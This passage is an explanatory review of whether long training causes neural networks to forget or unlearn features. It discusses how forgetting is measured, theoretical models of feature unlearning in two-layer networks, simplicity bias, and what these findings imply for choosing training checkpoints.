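# Whether longer training makes a neural network forget features, and what that means for choosing checkpoints

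## What it means for a network to learn, use and lose a feature

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training improves the weights by gradient descent. The training program measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones (the loss), computes a small change to each weight that would reduce the loss, makes those changes and repeats. The standard goal is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means making the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. A run usually goes through the same examples many times, and each full pass is called an epoch.

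During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and at the end someone has to choose one to use. In some settings, a network that keeps training on one unchanging task can lose something it learned earlier, or come to depend on a clue that merely tends to accompany the right answer, so the last checkpoint may not be the best choice. It is hard to judge how common this is, partly because researchers use the word "forgetting" for several different events. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that decades of study have produced no unified definition.

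### A bird classifier and two of its checkpoints

A network that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds could use the shape of the bird or the background, since ducks mostly appear on water. Both are features, meaning properties of the input that the network's internal activity represents and that can help predict the label. Shape is a core feature because it predicts the label in every setting of interest, while background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

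Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of this kind, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that used only the background would classify about 95% of the training images correctly, and ERM alone puts little pressure on it to use other features until it has to fit the exceptions.

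New photographs from the same source as the training data, with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, are in-distribution. Photographs from a different source, such as a zoo where the ducks stand on concrete, are out-of-distribution. To anticipate failures on out-of-distribution photographs without collecting any, one can sort the test images into four groups by bird and background and measure the model's accuracy on each. The lowest of the four is the worst-group accuracy, and the worst group is often one where relying on the spurious feature gives the wrong answer.

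Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds, starting from weights pretrained on other photographs. After one epoch, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average but only 6.7% in the worst group. After 300 epochs with the same settings, these figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. The average rose by only 3.5 points, so it did not reveal the 53-point gain in the worst group.

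In this case the late checkpoint is better on both counts, but it is much less clear what changed inside the network. The early result fits simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest features that predict the label. By the end the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it still got 40% of the worst test group wrong. It may have come to rely more on shape. It may also have memorised some of the 56 by details peculiar to each image, such as a branch in the background. It probably did both to some extent, but accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

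### Four losses and one thing that never happened

Telling them apart requires looking inside the network. The activations just before the last layer are a list of numbers, the network's representation of a photograph. The last layer, called the readout, takes weighted sums of those numbers and turns them into a prediction. If training continues, with a checkpoint saved at every epoch, and somebody reports that the classifier has "forgotten" what a duck looks like, that could mean at least four things.

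Forgetting could mean that the network lost a correct prediction. For example, it might classify a photograph of a mallard on grass correctly at epoch 40 and incorrectly at epoch 41. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) call this a forgetting event and count such events for each training example over a run. To save computation, they check an example only when it comes up for training, so their counts are lower bounds. The method needs no access to the network's internals, and tracking test images the same way gives a forget fraction. But predictions are weak evidence of whether a feature was lost or kept. The prediction for a photograph near the decision boundary can flip after a tiny change in the weights, with every feature intact. A feature can also disappear while the predictions stay correct, because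 the network can use the background instead.

Alternatively, the network's reliance may have shifted, meaning how much its output changes when a feature changes. For the bird classifier, we can test reliance on the background by pasting the same duck onto a forest and measuring how often the answer changes. Artificial data allows a cleaner test. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) computes the correlation between the network's answers and each feature on data where the core and spurious features agree only half the time, so that reliance on one is not mistaken for reliance on the other.

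In ordinary photographs, researchers can't swap an object's shape as cleanly as its background, so they usually damage one kind of information and measure the drop in accuracy. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested a standard ResNet-50 this way. It kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that shuffling may destroy more of the information that identifies the object. They distorted shape more gently, estimated how much each distortion made the categories harder to tell apart, and compared texture and shape at equal damage. In that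 comparison, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the loss of texture than from the loss of shape, the reverse of the earlier result.

This is a serious problem for comparing how much a network relies on each of two features. It matters less for tracking a single feature through a training run, because the distortion removes the same information at every checkpoint.

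A network can come to rely less on a feature without losing it from its representation. For example, the readout can put more weight on background while the activations carry shape as clearly as before. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about networks whose output follows texture. To find out whether a feature is still there, researchers freeze the representation and fit a new readout, usually called a probe, to predict the feature. The feature's decodability is how well the probe predicts it. Qiu and colleagues measured both decodability and reliance throughout training. They measured decodability by refitting the last layer on balanced data, which is called last-layer retraining when the aim is to repair a classifier.

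Decodability can fall because a feature fades or because it is erased. A faded feature is still in the representation but has shrunk, so a readout needs large weights to recover it. An erased feature is no longer in the representation, so no readout can recover it.

For linear readouts, which only take weighted sums and add a constant, the condition for erasure is known exactly. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on deliberately removing concepts from representations, proves that no linear readout can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the feature. In the bird example, the average activations for duck-shaped and sparrow-shaped images would have to be identical.

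Even that does not rule out a nonlinear readout. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example with two groups of two points each, in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after linear erasure. The result also depends on how the readout is scored. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a linear score can still be useful for ranking pairs of examples when the groups have equal averages. Most probes in this literature are linear, so a probe at chance shows that a linear readout cannot find the feature but does not establish that the feature is fully erased. The feature may also survive in an earlier layer.

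A network that never learned a feature can look, in its final checkpoint, as if it forgot it. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how this happens. Once a network has learned one feature well enough to classify an example, the loss on that example is close to zero, and so is its contribution to the gradient. Features in the same example that the network learns more slowly then get hardly any training signal. In the paper's illustration, a small network classifies points that differ along a horizontal and a vertical axis. When the points are shifted slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate the two classes, the network ignores the vertical axis entirely.

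Showing that a network lost a feature requires an earlier checkpoint, because the feature must have been more decodable at some point than it is at the end of training. The comparison should include the untrained network, because random weights already preserve much of the information in the input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, showed untrained networks images of large letters made up of small letters. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet could identify either the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. They also trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. One feature always ended up much more decodable than the other, and the other was sometimes less decodable than it had been in the untrained network. Because the lost decodability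 came from the random starting weights, whether to count this as forgetting is a matter of judgment.

### How much of a faded feature a probe recovers

A small calculation shows how far the verdict can depend on the probe. Let the core feature be c, equal to +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the representation contain it as a single number, e times c. The scale e measures how strongly the feature is present. A readout multiplies that number by a weight w, and the aim is to get c back. Most fitting procedures also penalise large weights, with some strength λ, so the quantity to minimise is

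(1 − we)² + λw²

The first term is the squared error, since c² is always 1. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = e/(e² + λ). The readout then returns we times c, so the share of the feature it recovers is

we = e²/(e² + λ)

| Scale e | Weight w, λ = 0.01 | Share recovered, λ = 0.01 | Weight w, λ = 0 | Share recovered, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99% | 1 | 100% |
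| 0.1 | 5 | 50% | 10 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 100% |

With the penalty, shrinking the feature a hundredfold takes it from almost fully recovered to almost absent. Without the penalty, the only change is that the readout needs a weight of 100. Every readout fails only at e = 0, which is also the only point where the averages for the two kinds of bird are equal, as the theorem in *LEACE* requires.

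The result also depends on how the probe is scored. A probe scored only on the sign of c would get 100% on every row of the table, since even 1% of c has the same sign as c. Two studies could therefore probe the same checkpoint correctly, with one reporting that the feature is intact and the other that it has vanished.

Even an unpenalised probe can read a faded feature reliably only if nothing else in the representation is of comparable size, and real activations contain noise. If random noise of variance 0.01 is added to the signal, the expected squared error of an unpenalised readout is (1 − we)² + 0.01w². This is the same expression as before, so no choice of weight can do better than the middle column. Noise also causes sign errors. If it is bell-shaped, the readout gets about 84% of signs right at e = 0.1 and 54%, which is close to chance, at e = 0.01.

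### When the training data change

Most research on forgetting concerns networks that learn one task and then train on another, instead of training longer on the same task. Their performance on the first task collapses. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and the field that studies it is continual learning. If the bird classifier spent its next 300 epochs on photographs of aircraft, telling a duck from a sparrow would no longer reduce its loss.

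On a fixed task, the network trains on every duck photograph once per epoch. It can lose the shape feature only if something else keeps the loss low on those photographs, so explanations of such forgetting tend to involve simpler features or memorisation. Qiu and colleagues call forgetting on a single task "in-distribution forgetting" to distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting.

The distinction is less sharp over short stretches of training, because each step uses only a small batch of examples and so resembles a tiny task. Toneva and colleagues drew 10,000 images at random from one dataset, split them in half and trained on the halves in turn, 20 epochs at a time. Performance dropped somewhat on the half not in use. Sanati and colleagues likewise find that gradient descent loses information on data whose distribution never changes. Their measure tracks changes in a network's predictions,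 so it could miss the loss of a feature that no prediction depends on.

Research on continual learning has produced the most careful vocabulary for what happens to a feature inside a network. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes shallow forgetting, the drop in the network's own accuracy on an old task, from deep forgetting, the drop in a linear probe's accuracy on the same task. Networks often show a lot of shallow forgetting but little deep forgetting.

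*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting at the level of single features. It represents each feature as a vector in activation space, whose length is the feature's strength. Training can shorten the vector (fading) or turn it towards the vectors of other features (overlap). The vector can also move while the readout stays where it was, so that the readout picks up the wrong signal (readout misalignment). Refitting the readout corrects this misalignment as long as the feature does not overlap too much with others.

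They measure that room by a feature's allocated capacity, which is the fourth power of its arrow's length divided by the sum of its squared inner products with every arrow in the layer, including itself. For two features that lie along the same line, with lengths e and s, the first feature's capacity is e²/(e² + s²). This is the formula from the bird example with s² in place of λ, so a competing feature of length 0.1 does as much harm as a penalty of 0.01, and later layers cannot undo that harm. If a feature's arrow is at right angles to all the others, shrinking it does not reduce its capacity until its length reaches zero.

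Weight decay is one cause of fading that applies with little change to a single long run. This common setting pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step, including in directions that no longer help lower the loss. In the late phase of training that Lanzillotta and colleagues analyse, each step multiplies what remains of an old class in those directions by one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, the remainder falls to a tenth in about 46,000 steps. A core feature that still lowers the loss would receive gradient that counteracts the decay, but one that the background or memorisation has made redundant might not.

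## Mathematical models of features lost in long training

A feature can fade without any weight decay. Theorists have found cases where a two-layer network learns a feature and then loses it while training on one fixed task. In this "feature unlearning", the network's alignment with the true feature rises early in training and later falls towards zero. These networks are much simpler than a bird classifier, but a few equations describe their whole training run, so theorists can work out why the feature is lost.

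### Unlearning when the network reuses its examples

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied a network with m neurons in a single hidden layer. Its output for an input x is

f(x) = (1/m) × [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)]

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs with its first-layer weights w, then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, to produce its response. The network multiplies each response by a second-layer weight a and averages the results to get its output. The responses are the representation, and the second layer is the readout. The vectors w always have length one, so training can change only their direction.

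The task has a single feature to find, a hidden direction u. Each input x consists of d independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and its label is φ(u·x) plus random noise, where φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The alignment v is the inner product of a neuron's weight vector w with u. It is close to 0 for a random neuron in high dimension and is 1 when the neuron points exactly along u.

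The network trains on the same n examples throughout, by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. All second-layer weights start at the same value, which does not depend on the width m, and by symmetry every neuron keeps the same a and the same v. The analysis takes n, d and m to be very large while holding n/(md) fixed. This ratio is roughly the number of training examples per weight, and it is 0.3 in the main simulations. Training passes through three regimes, depending on how the training time t compares with m.

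In the first, feature learning, t does not grow with m. The neurons turn towards u, and the training and test errors fall together. If the activation and the target are the same function, a and v both approach 1, and the test error falls to the minimum that the noise allows.

Extended feature learning covers times much longer than 1 but much shorter than m. The training error keeps falling slowly, the test error stays roughly constant, and the second-layer weights grow slowly.

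When t reaches the order of m, the network begins to overfit and unlearn. The second-layer weights grow to the order of √m and the alignment falls to the order of 1/√m. The training error goes to zero, so the network fits even the noise in the labels, and the test error rises.

The second-layer weights have to grow because small ones cannot fit noise. A theorem that Peter Bartlett proved in 1996 shows that the amount of noise such a network can fit is at most proportional to the average size of its second-layer weights times √(d/n). Since √(d/n) shrinks as 1/√m, the weights must reach the order of √m before the network can fit noise of a fixed size. When Montanari and Urbani replaced the labels with pure noise, the second-layer weights grew to the same order in the same time.

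The growth is slow because the push towards larger weights is weak in a wide network. After the network learns the feature, a drifts upwards by an amount proportional to t/m, which becomes noticeable only when t is comparable to m. With noiseless labels and a matching activation there would be no drift, because a perfectly aligned network would fit every example and have zero gradient.

As a drifts, the neurons' directions adjust quickly, so they stay close to where they would settle if a were frozen at its current value. When a is of order √m, turning towards u by an amount of order 1/√m is enough to produce an output of ordinary size. The rest of each neuron's direction can then fit the noise in individual examples.

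The test error ends at the level of a kernel method, meaning a model whose features are fixed before training and which learns only how to weight them. In this setting a kernel method recovers only the best straight-line approximation to φ. Its test error is

½ × [noise variance + variance of the nonlinear part of the target + γ²B]

where γ is a/√m and B is the variance of the nonlinear part of the activation. The last term comes from neurons pointing in more or less random directions, whose nonlinear responses do not quite average out.

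In one of the simulated cases, the activation and target are the same function, with variance 0.9 in the linear part and 0.167 in the nonlinear part, and the noise variance is 0.09. At the end of the first regime, the test error is close to 0.045, half the noise variance. At the kernel level, it is at least ½ × (0.09 + 0.167), or about 0.128, nearly three times as high.

The starting weights also affect the outcome. If a is of order √m at the start, the network goes almost directly to the straight-line approximation. Its neurons then move at right angles to u, and the training error falls while the test error does not improve. The final network resembles one that has unlearned the feature, even though this network never learned the feature in the first place.

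The mathematical support for these results is mixed. Montanari and Urbani use dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from statistical physics that reduces the equations for how all the weights change to equations for a few averages. They replace the network's errors on the training examples with Gaussian random functions that have the same means and covariances. They then solve the equations partly by numerical integration and partly by approximation for large m. The predicted curves closely match ordinary stochastic gradient descent on real two-layer networks with 200 input dimensions.

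The rigorous proofs cover much less. One bounds the growth of the second-layer weights, which keeps the gap between training and test error small as long as t is much less than the fourth root of m. Another shows that the network follows the simple feature-learning equations up to a time that grows only as the cube root of log m. Both concern the period before unlearning, so the evidence for unlearning comes from the physics calculation and the simulations.

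If the calculation is right, the best time to stop training is the end of the feature-learning regime, and wider networks overfit later when the number of examples per weight stays the same. A held-out set would also reveal the fall in alignment, because test error rises at the same time.

However, a rising test error does not by itself show that a network is losing a feature. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) analyses a random-feature model, in which the features are random and fixed, and training adjusts only their weights. Each example has the same label noise in every epoch. The loss gets worse late in training, even though the model cannot have lost any features. Averaging the predictions of several such models reduces this effect. The evidence for unlearning in the two-layer network is therefore the fall in v.

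### Unlearning on fresh data

A network can unlearn features without overfitting. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, analysed nearly the same network and task but drew a new batch of examples at every step. The network never trains on the same example twice, so memorising one brings no benefit.

Let z be the position of an input along the hidden direction. Hermite polynomials split both the target and the activation into a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The first two polynomials are z and z² − 1, and all of them are uncorrelated with one another when z follows a bell curve. Let c*ₖ be the coefficient of the degree-k part of the target, and cₖ the corresponding coefficient of the activation.

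Each neuron points partly along the hidden direction, with alignment R, and partly in a random direction of its own. In an infinitely wide network the random parts average out, and the averaging multiplies the degree-k part of the activation by Rᵏ. The degree-k part of the output therefore has the coefficient

a × cₖ × Rᵏ

To reproduce the target, the network would have to match c*ₖ at every degree, with only a and R to adjust. Two equations describe how they change:

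dR/dτ = ½ a (1 − R²) [2S′(R) − aT′(R)]

da/dτ = S(R) − aT(R)

Here S(R) is the sum of k! c*ₖ cₖ Rᵏ over all degrees, and it measures how well the averaged responses overlap with the target. T(R) is the sum of k! cₖ² R²ᵏ and measures the size of those responses. A prime marks a derivative. The time τ is the number of steps times the learning rate, divided by the width. Label noise appears in neither equation because it averages out with fresh data.

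At the start R is zero, so S and T are zero and a does not move. R rises quickly until the square bracket in its equation vanishes, which happens when

a = 2S′(R)/T′(R)

In a plot of R against a, this condition is a curve called the critical manifold. From then on, a changes slowly and R adjusts with it, which keeps the network on the curve. Whether the feature survives depends on the direction in which a drifts. If a grows without limit, R has to shrink, because for small R the curve is approximately a = (c*₁/c₁)/R.

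The product aR then settles at c*₁/c₁, the value at which the network reproduces the linear part of the target. The quadratic part scales as aR² = (aR)R, so it falls to zero with R. Every higher-order part contains more factors of R and vanishes faster. The network therefore retains only the linear part of the target, as it does when it overfits reused data.

A small example shows why gradient descent would do this. Suppose the activation is z + (z² − 1) and the target is z − (z² − 1), so that the quadratic parts have opposite signs. The network's output is aR times z plus aR² times (z² − 1), and its expected loss, leaving out the noise, is

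½(1 − aR)² + (1 + aR²)²

The first term rewards a larger aR, up to 1. The second penalises any positive aR², since the target has −1 there. With a positive, the network can satisfy the first term at almost no cost in the second by making R tiny and a huge. Solving the equations from a = 1 gives these values:

| Training time τ | a | R | Linear part aR (target 1) | Quadratic part aR² (target −1) | Loss |
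|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| under 1 | 1 | 0.194 | 0.19 | 0.038 | 1.40 |
| about 430 | 10 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.050 | 1.15 |
| about 185,000 | 100 | 0.0096 | 0.96 | 0.009 | 1.02 |
| limit | infinite | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

After the first moments of training, the alignment falls by a factor of 20 between the second and fourth rows, while the loss falls throughout training. The loss is the error on new data from the same source, so testing on a held-out set would not reveal the drop in alignment. Anyone choosing a checkpoint by validation loss would pick the last one, which performs best on the task but is the least aligned with the feature. This would matter if someone planned to reuse the first layer for a task that depends on z in a different way.

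The network is also moving toward a poor solution. It could fit the target perfectly with a = −1 and R = −1, because flipping both signs reverses the quadratic part and leaves the linear part unchanged. Gradient descent never reaches that solution when a starts positive.

Imai and colleagues give general conditions for unlearning. Let k₁ be the lowest degree of two or more in the activation, and k₀ the lowest such degree that the activation and target share. Their theorem applies when k₀ + 1 is greater than 2k₁, for instance when the activation has a quadratic part but the lowest nonlinear degree it shares with the target is four. It also applies when k₀ + 1 is less than 2k₁ and the activation and target have coefficients of opposite sign at degree k₀, as in the example above, where both degrees are two. In both cases, turning the neurons towards the hidden direction gives the output a curve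 that the target doesn't have, and shrinking R can remove it.

The second-layer weights must also start on the part of the critical manifold where the drift leads to larger a. In the quadratic example, any positive starting weight meets this condition, but more complicated targets require a large enough starting weight. Imai and colleagues simulated a network whose first five coefficients are all 1, learning a target with coefficients 1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. They used starting weights of 5, 9 and 10. Their criterion puts the boundary at about 9.3, so only the run from 10 starts on the side that leads to unlearning. In the other two runs, R grows instead, sometimes in sudden jumps that also lower the loss sharply.

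Unlearning slows down as it proceeds. If k₀ + 1 is greater than 2k₁, R falls as τ to the power −1/(2k₁). With k₁ = 2 the power is −1/4, so each halving of R requires 16 times as much total training. If k₀ + 1 is less than 2k₁, the power is −1/(k₀ + 1), which is −1/3 in the quadratic example, so each halving requires 8 times as much. Numerical solutions of the equations gave slopes close to these values.

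In an infinitely wide network, the feature fades but can still be recovered. The average over neurons contains a clean copy of z, with size proportional to R, and a readout weight proportional to 1/R restores it, as in the bird example with no penalty on the weights. In a network with m neurons, their random responses add noise of order 1/√m to the average, and a large readout weight amplifies this noise along with the signal. The networks of Montanari and Urbani end with an alignment that is also of order 1/√m, so an equal-weight readout returns comparable amounts of signal and noise.

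The symptoms are similar in the two analyses, but the causes differ. The equations for the feature-learning regime on reused data are the same as the two above, apart from the unit of time. When the activation and the target are the same function and have a linear part, the network reaches perfect alignment under these equations and stays there. Montanari and Urbani still found unlearning in that matched case, because the network fitted the noise in a finite set of examples. With fresh data, the cause is a mismatch between what the neurons compute and what the target requires, so memorisation can cause feature unlearning but is not necessary for it.

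The fresh-data theorem is proved for a simplified system in which R changes infinitely faster than a. Imai and colleagues justify this simplification with numerical solutions and, for small R, with a calculation showing that the ratio of the slow rate to the fast one is at most of order R⁴. They also trained real networks of 500 and 1,000 neurons for up to 10,000 steps. Alignment gradually declined while the second-layer weights grew, as predicted. At a learning rate of 1, however, these runs last only 20 and 10 units of τ respectively, so they test only the beginning of the decline.

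### A few directions take over

The unlearning models have only one feature, so they can't show a simple feature displacing others. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) come closer to addressing this in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. They study which directions the neurons end up pointing in when a two-layer network, starting from weights very close to zero, is trained to sort points into two classes. They use "simplicity bias" to mean that a small set of neurons, clustered in a few directions, controls the output no matter how many neurons the network has.

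While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero for every example, so every example counts equally in the gradient. The neurons then have almost no effect on one another. How fast a neuron grows depends only on its direction v, through the function

G(v) = (1/2n) × the sum over examples of (label × the neuron's response)

where the label is +1 or −1. Each neuron turns towards a direction where G is strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of its second-layer weight, and grows exponentially as it turns. Small differences in the growth rate become large differences in size. When the prominent neurons have reached a small size r, all the others are no larger than about r to the power 1 + κ, for some positive κ. With r = 0.01 and κ = 0.5, for example, they would be ten times smaller than the prominent ones, and a smaller start widens the gap.

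Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that this clustering occurs, without assuming that a straight line can separate the classes, and that it persists while the prominent neurons grow from a tiny size to an ordinary one. The number of directions depends on the data, not on the number of neurons.

What happens after that is harder to prove, and the proof covers only data arranged like the logical function XOR. Points of one class cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and points of the other class around (0, 1) and (0, −1). The points may also have further coordinates that don't determine the class. No straight line separates the classes, and G has exactly four extreme directions, one through each cluster. If the clusters are tight, 20 randomly initialised neurons have a nearly 99% chance of capturing all four directions.

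The logistic loss used here never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the weights even after the network classifies every example correctly. According to the theorem, as training continues, the share of the weights belonging to neurons outside the four cluster directions goes to zero. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as the network forgetting all features except those it learned at the start.

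That conclusion depends on an assumption. Because each group of aligned neurons behaves like a single larger neuron, the proof compares the network with one that has only four neurons, and assumes that those four keep pointing along the cluster directions and end up with weights of equal size. The assumption has good support but no complete proof:

- The four-neuron network reaches perfect training accuracy, provided the clusters are very tight and the starting weights fall within certain limits.
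- The assumed final state is a local optimum of the margin, the smallest distance by which the network gets any example right relative to the size of its weights. Gradient descent on this loss tends towards such states.
- In a simulation, four neurons starting at sizes from 0.0001 down to 0.0000001 ended up almost equal.

A simulation of a full network with 4,096 neurons also ended with nearly all of them along the predicted four directions.

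"Forgetting" is a strong word for this result, because the theorem concerns the neurons' share of the total weight, which can go to zero without the neurons shrinking. The theorem also doesn't show that the neglected neurons ever held a useful feature that a probe could have read at an earlier checkpoint. The four surviving directions are the right ones for XOR, so the network loses nothing it needs for that task. Any harm would appear only on another task or on out-of-distribution data. The experiments that look for such harm test networks on images that pair a digit with a photograph.

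### Models in which nothing is lost

Two other analyses include both a core feature and a spurious one, and the core feature does not decline in either. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) consider examples in which each feature usually points to the correct label. In their main illustration, the core feature is wrong in 25% of examples. The spurious feature is wrong in 10% of examples from one source and 20% from another, so it is more accurate on average.

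The theorem covers empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with a linear activation and a fixed second layer. The weights on both features grow at every step, but the weight on the spurious feature always grows by more. The proof tracks the sum and the difference of the two weights. Examples in which the features agree determine how the sum changes, and examples in which they conflict determine how the difference changes. Because the spurious feature predicts the correct label in most of the conflicting examples, the difference keeps growing in its favour.

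The equations in the proof also show that, with plenty of data and negligible noise, each feature's contribution to the output approaches the logarithm of its odds of being right as training continues. For the core feature that is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, and for the spurious feature log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. The spurious feature therefore determines the prediction whenever the two conflict, but the core feature remains substantial however long the network trains. Chen and colleagues use this result to explain why last-layer retraining can repair a classifier that relies on the background. Stopping early would not help here, since the core feature is weaker at every earlier checkpoint.

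In Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, the network barely learns the core feature in the first place. The core feature is always right but faint, while the spurious feature is right in a fraction α of the examples and much stronger. The activation is cubic, so the gradient on each feature grows with the square of the progress already made. If x measures how well the network has learned a feature, each step adds

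η × A × x²

where η is the learning rate and A increases with the cube of the feature's strength. Growth of this kind is slow for a long time and then explosive. By the time the stronger feature takes off, the weaker one has hardly moved.

Suppose the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature and right in 95% of the examples, as in Waterbirds. Its A is then at least 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 times the core feature's, up to constant factors. If both features start from the same x, the core feature grows by at most about 16% by the time the spurious feature has grown large. According to the theorem, a network at this stage follows the spurious feature, so its accuracy is α on average and zero in the worst group.

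The theorem covers only the time until the network has learned the spurious feature. At that point, the loss on the majority of examples starts to fall and the exceptions begin to carry more weight in the gradient. The theorem fits the first epoch of Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds run but does not cover the later rise in worst-group accuracy.

Deng and colleagues draw a practical lesson about the start of training rather than its end. If the spurious feature predicts the label correctly in exactly half of the examples, its gradient is initially zero. Their method, progressive data expansion, therefore starts with a small balanced subset so that the network learns the core feature first, then gradually adds the rest of the data.

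### What the assumptions rule out

The analyses disagree about the fate of a feature largely because they make different assumptions.

| Analysis | Width | Starting weights | Noise | Data | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montanari and Urbani | Very large | Second-layer weights independent of width | Noisy labels | Same examples throughout | Feature learned, then lost |
| Imai and colleagues | Infinite | Second-layer weights equal and positive, sometimes above a threshold | Noisy labels, but the noise averages out | New examples at every step | Feature learned, then lost if activation and target are mismatched |
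| Tsoy and Konstantinov | Finite | Close to zero | Clean labels in the XOR case | Same examples throughout | A few directions dominate |
| Chen and colleagues | Finite, with a fixed second layer | Small and random | Both features sometimes wrong, other noise very small | Same examples throughout | Both features grow |
| Deng and colleagues | Finite, growing slowly with the input dimension | Small and random | Core feature always right | Same examples, early steps only | Core feature barely learned |

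Unlearning takes longer in wider networks. On fresh data, one unit of τ in a network of 1,000 neurons corresponds to 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 1. In the quadratic example, the alignment would fall from 0.194 to 0.070 in about 430,000 steps, and to 0.0096 in about 185 million. On reused data, a wider network also has to train for longer before unlearning starts. A real run could easily end before much unlearning had happened on either kind of data.

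In both unlearning models, the second-layer weights also grow without limit, which weight decay on that layer would prevent. In the quadratic example, shrinking *a* by about 0.1% per unit of τ would hold it at 10 and leave the alignment at 0.07. Weight decay can therefore preserve a feature in these models, whereas it makes features fade in the continual-learning analysis of Lanzillotta and colleagues.

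The theorem also assumes that every neuron has the same positive second-layer weight, which makes the equations tractable. It doesn't cover ordinary networks, which start with weights of both signs. In the quadratic example, neurons with negative weights could turn the opposite way and supply the missing quadratic part, so training might not make the network unlearn anything.

The models in which both features grow, or the core feature barely starts to, also have restrictions. Chen and colleagues keep the noise in each example so small that the network cannot use it to memorise anything within the training time considered. Their linear activation also rules out the kind of mismatch that drives unlearning on fresh data. Deng and colleagues stop before the network has to fit the exceptions, when memorising the minority examples would become important.

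None of the five analyses shows a network learning a core feature and then losing it to a spurious one. Two prove or calculate a decline in alignment, but their models have a single true feature and no spurious one. Two others include a spurious feature and find no decline. A model of the full sequence would need both features, a trainable readout and enough training time to fit the exceptions.

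## Experiments with planted simple and complex features

To interpret a long training run with a core feature, a spurious feature and exceptions to fit, researchers need to know what the features are, and nobody knows that for ordinary photographs. A picture of a duck contains an outline, feather texture, the colour of the water and many correlations that no one has listed. Researchers therefore plant the features by assembling each input from parts and choosing how often each part agrees with the label and how hard it is to learn. They can then shuffle one part across examples to measure how much the network relies on it, or fit a probe to measure how well that part can be decoded.

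### Networks that use only the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. If all positive examples lie on one side of zero and all negative ones on the other, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along an axis, the boundary needs four.

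Their main dataset had one simple feature and 49 banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They trained several types of network on it and then shuffled features across test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 banded features at once barely changed their accuracy or confidence. The result held for a wide network trained with 249 banded features. The same kinds of network could learn the banded features, reaching 100% accuracy on them when the simple feature was removed.

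Shah and colleagues found the same result with images. They stacked a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

In these datasets the simple feature is always right, so a network can ignore the complex features without losing accuracy. In a further test, the simple feature was uninformative in 10% of examples, so it could support at most 95% accuracy, while each of the banded features (now with seven bands) still supported 100%. Even after a search over training settings, the networks relied only on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, higher than the simple feature allows, apparently because they had memorised most of the ambiguous training examples instead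 of learning a complex feature that would have classified them correctly.

These results all concern which features a network relies on at the end of training. Shah and colleagues did not probe for the ignored features at successive checkpoints, so they cannot show that a network learned one and then lost it. Their theorem for a simplified version of the problem suggests that the network never learned them, because the weights on the complex feature hardly move from their random starting values.

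### The domino experiment

Tsoy and Konstantinov's theorem on XOR data suggested that a network would increasingly neglect everything except the simple features it learned first. They used stacked images to test whether this happens in an ordinary image network.

Each of their "dominoes" has a handwritten digit on top and a small colour photograph from one of ten classes below. In the training set, each digit is always paired with the same class, so a 1, for example, always sits above a car. The label is the class of the photograph, but the digit also predicts it perfectly. The photograph is therefore the core feature, and the digit is the spurious one.

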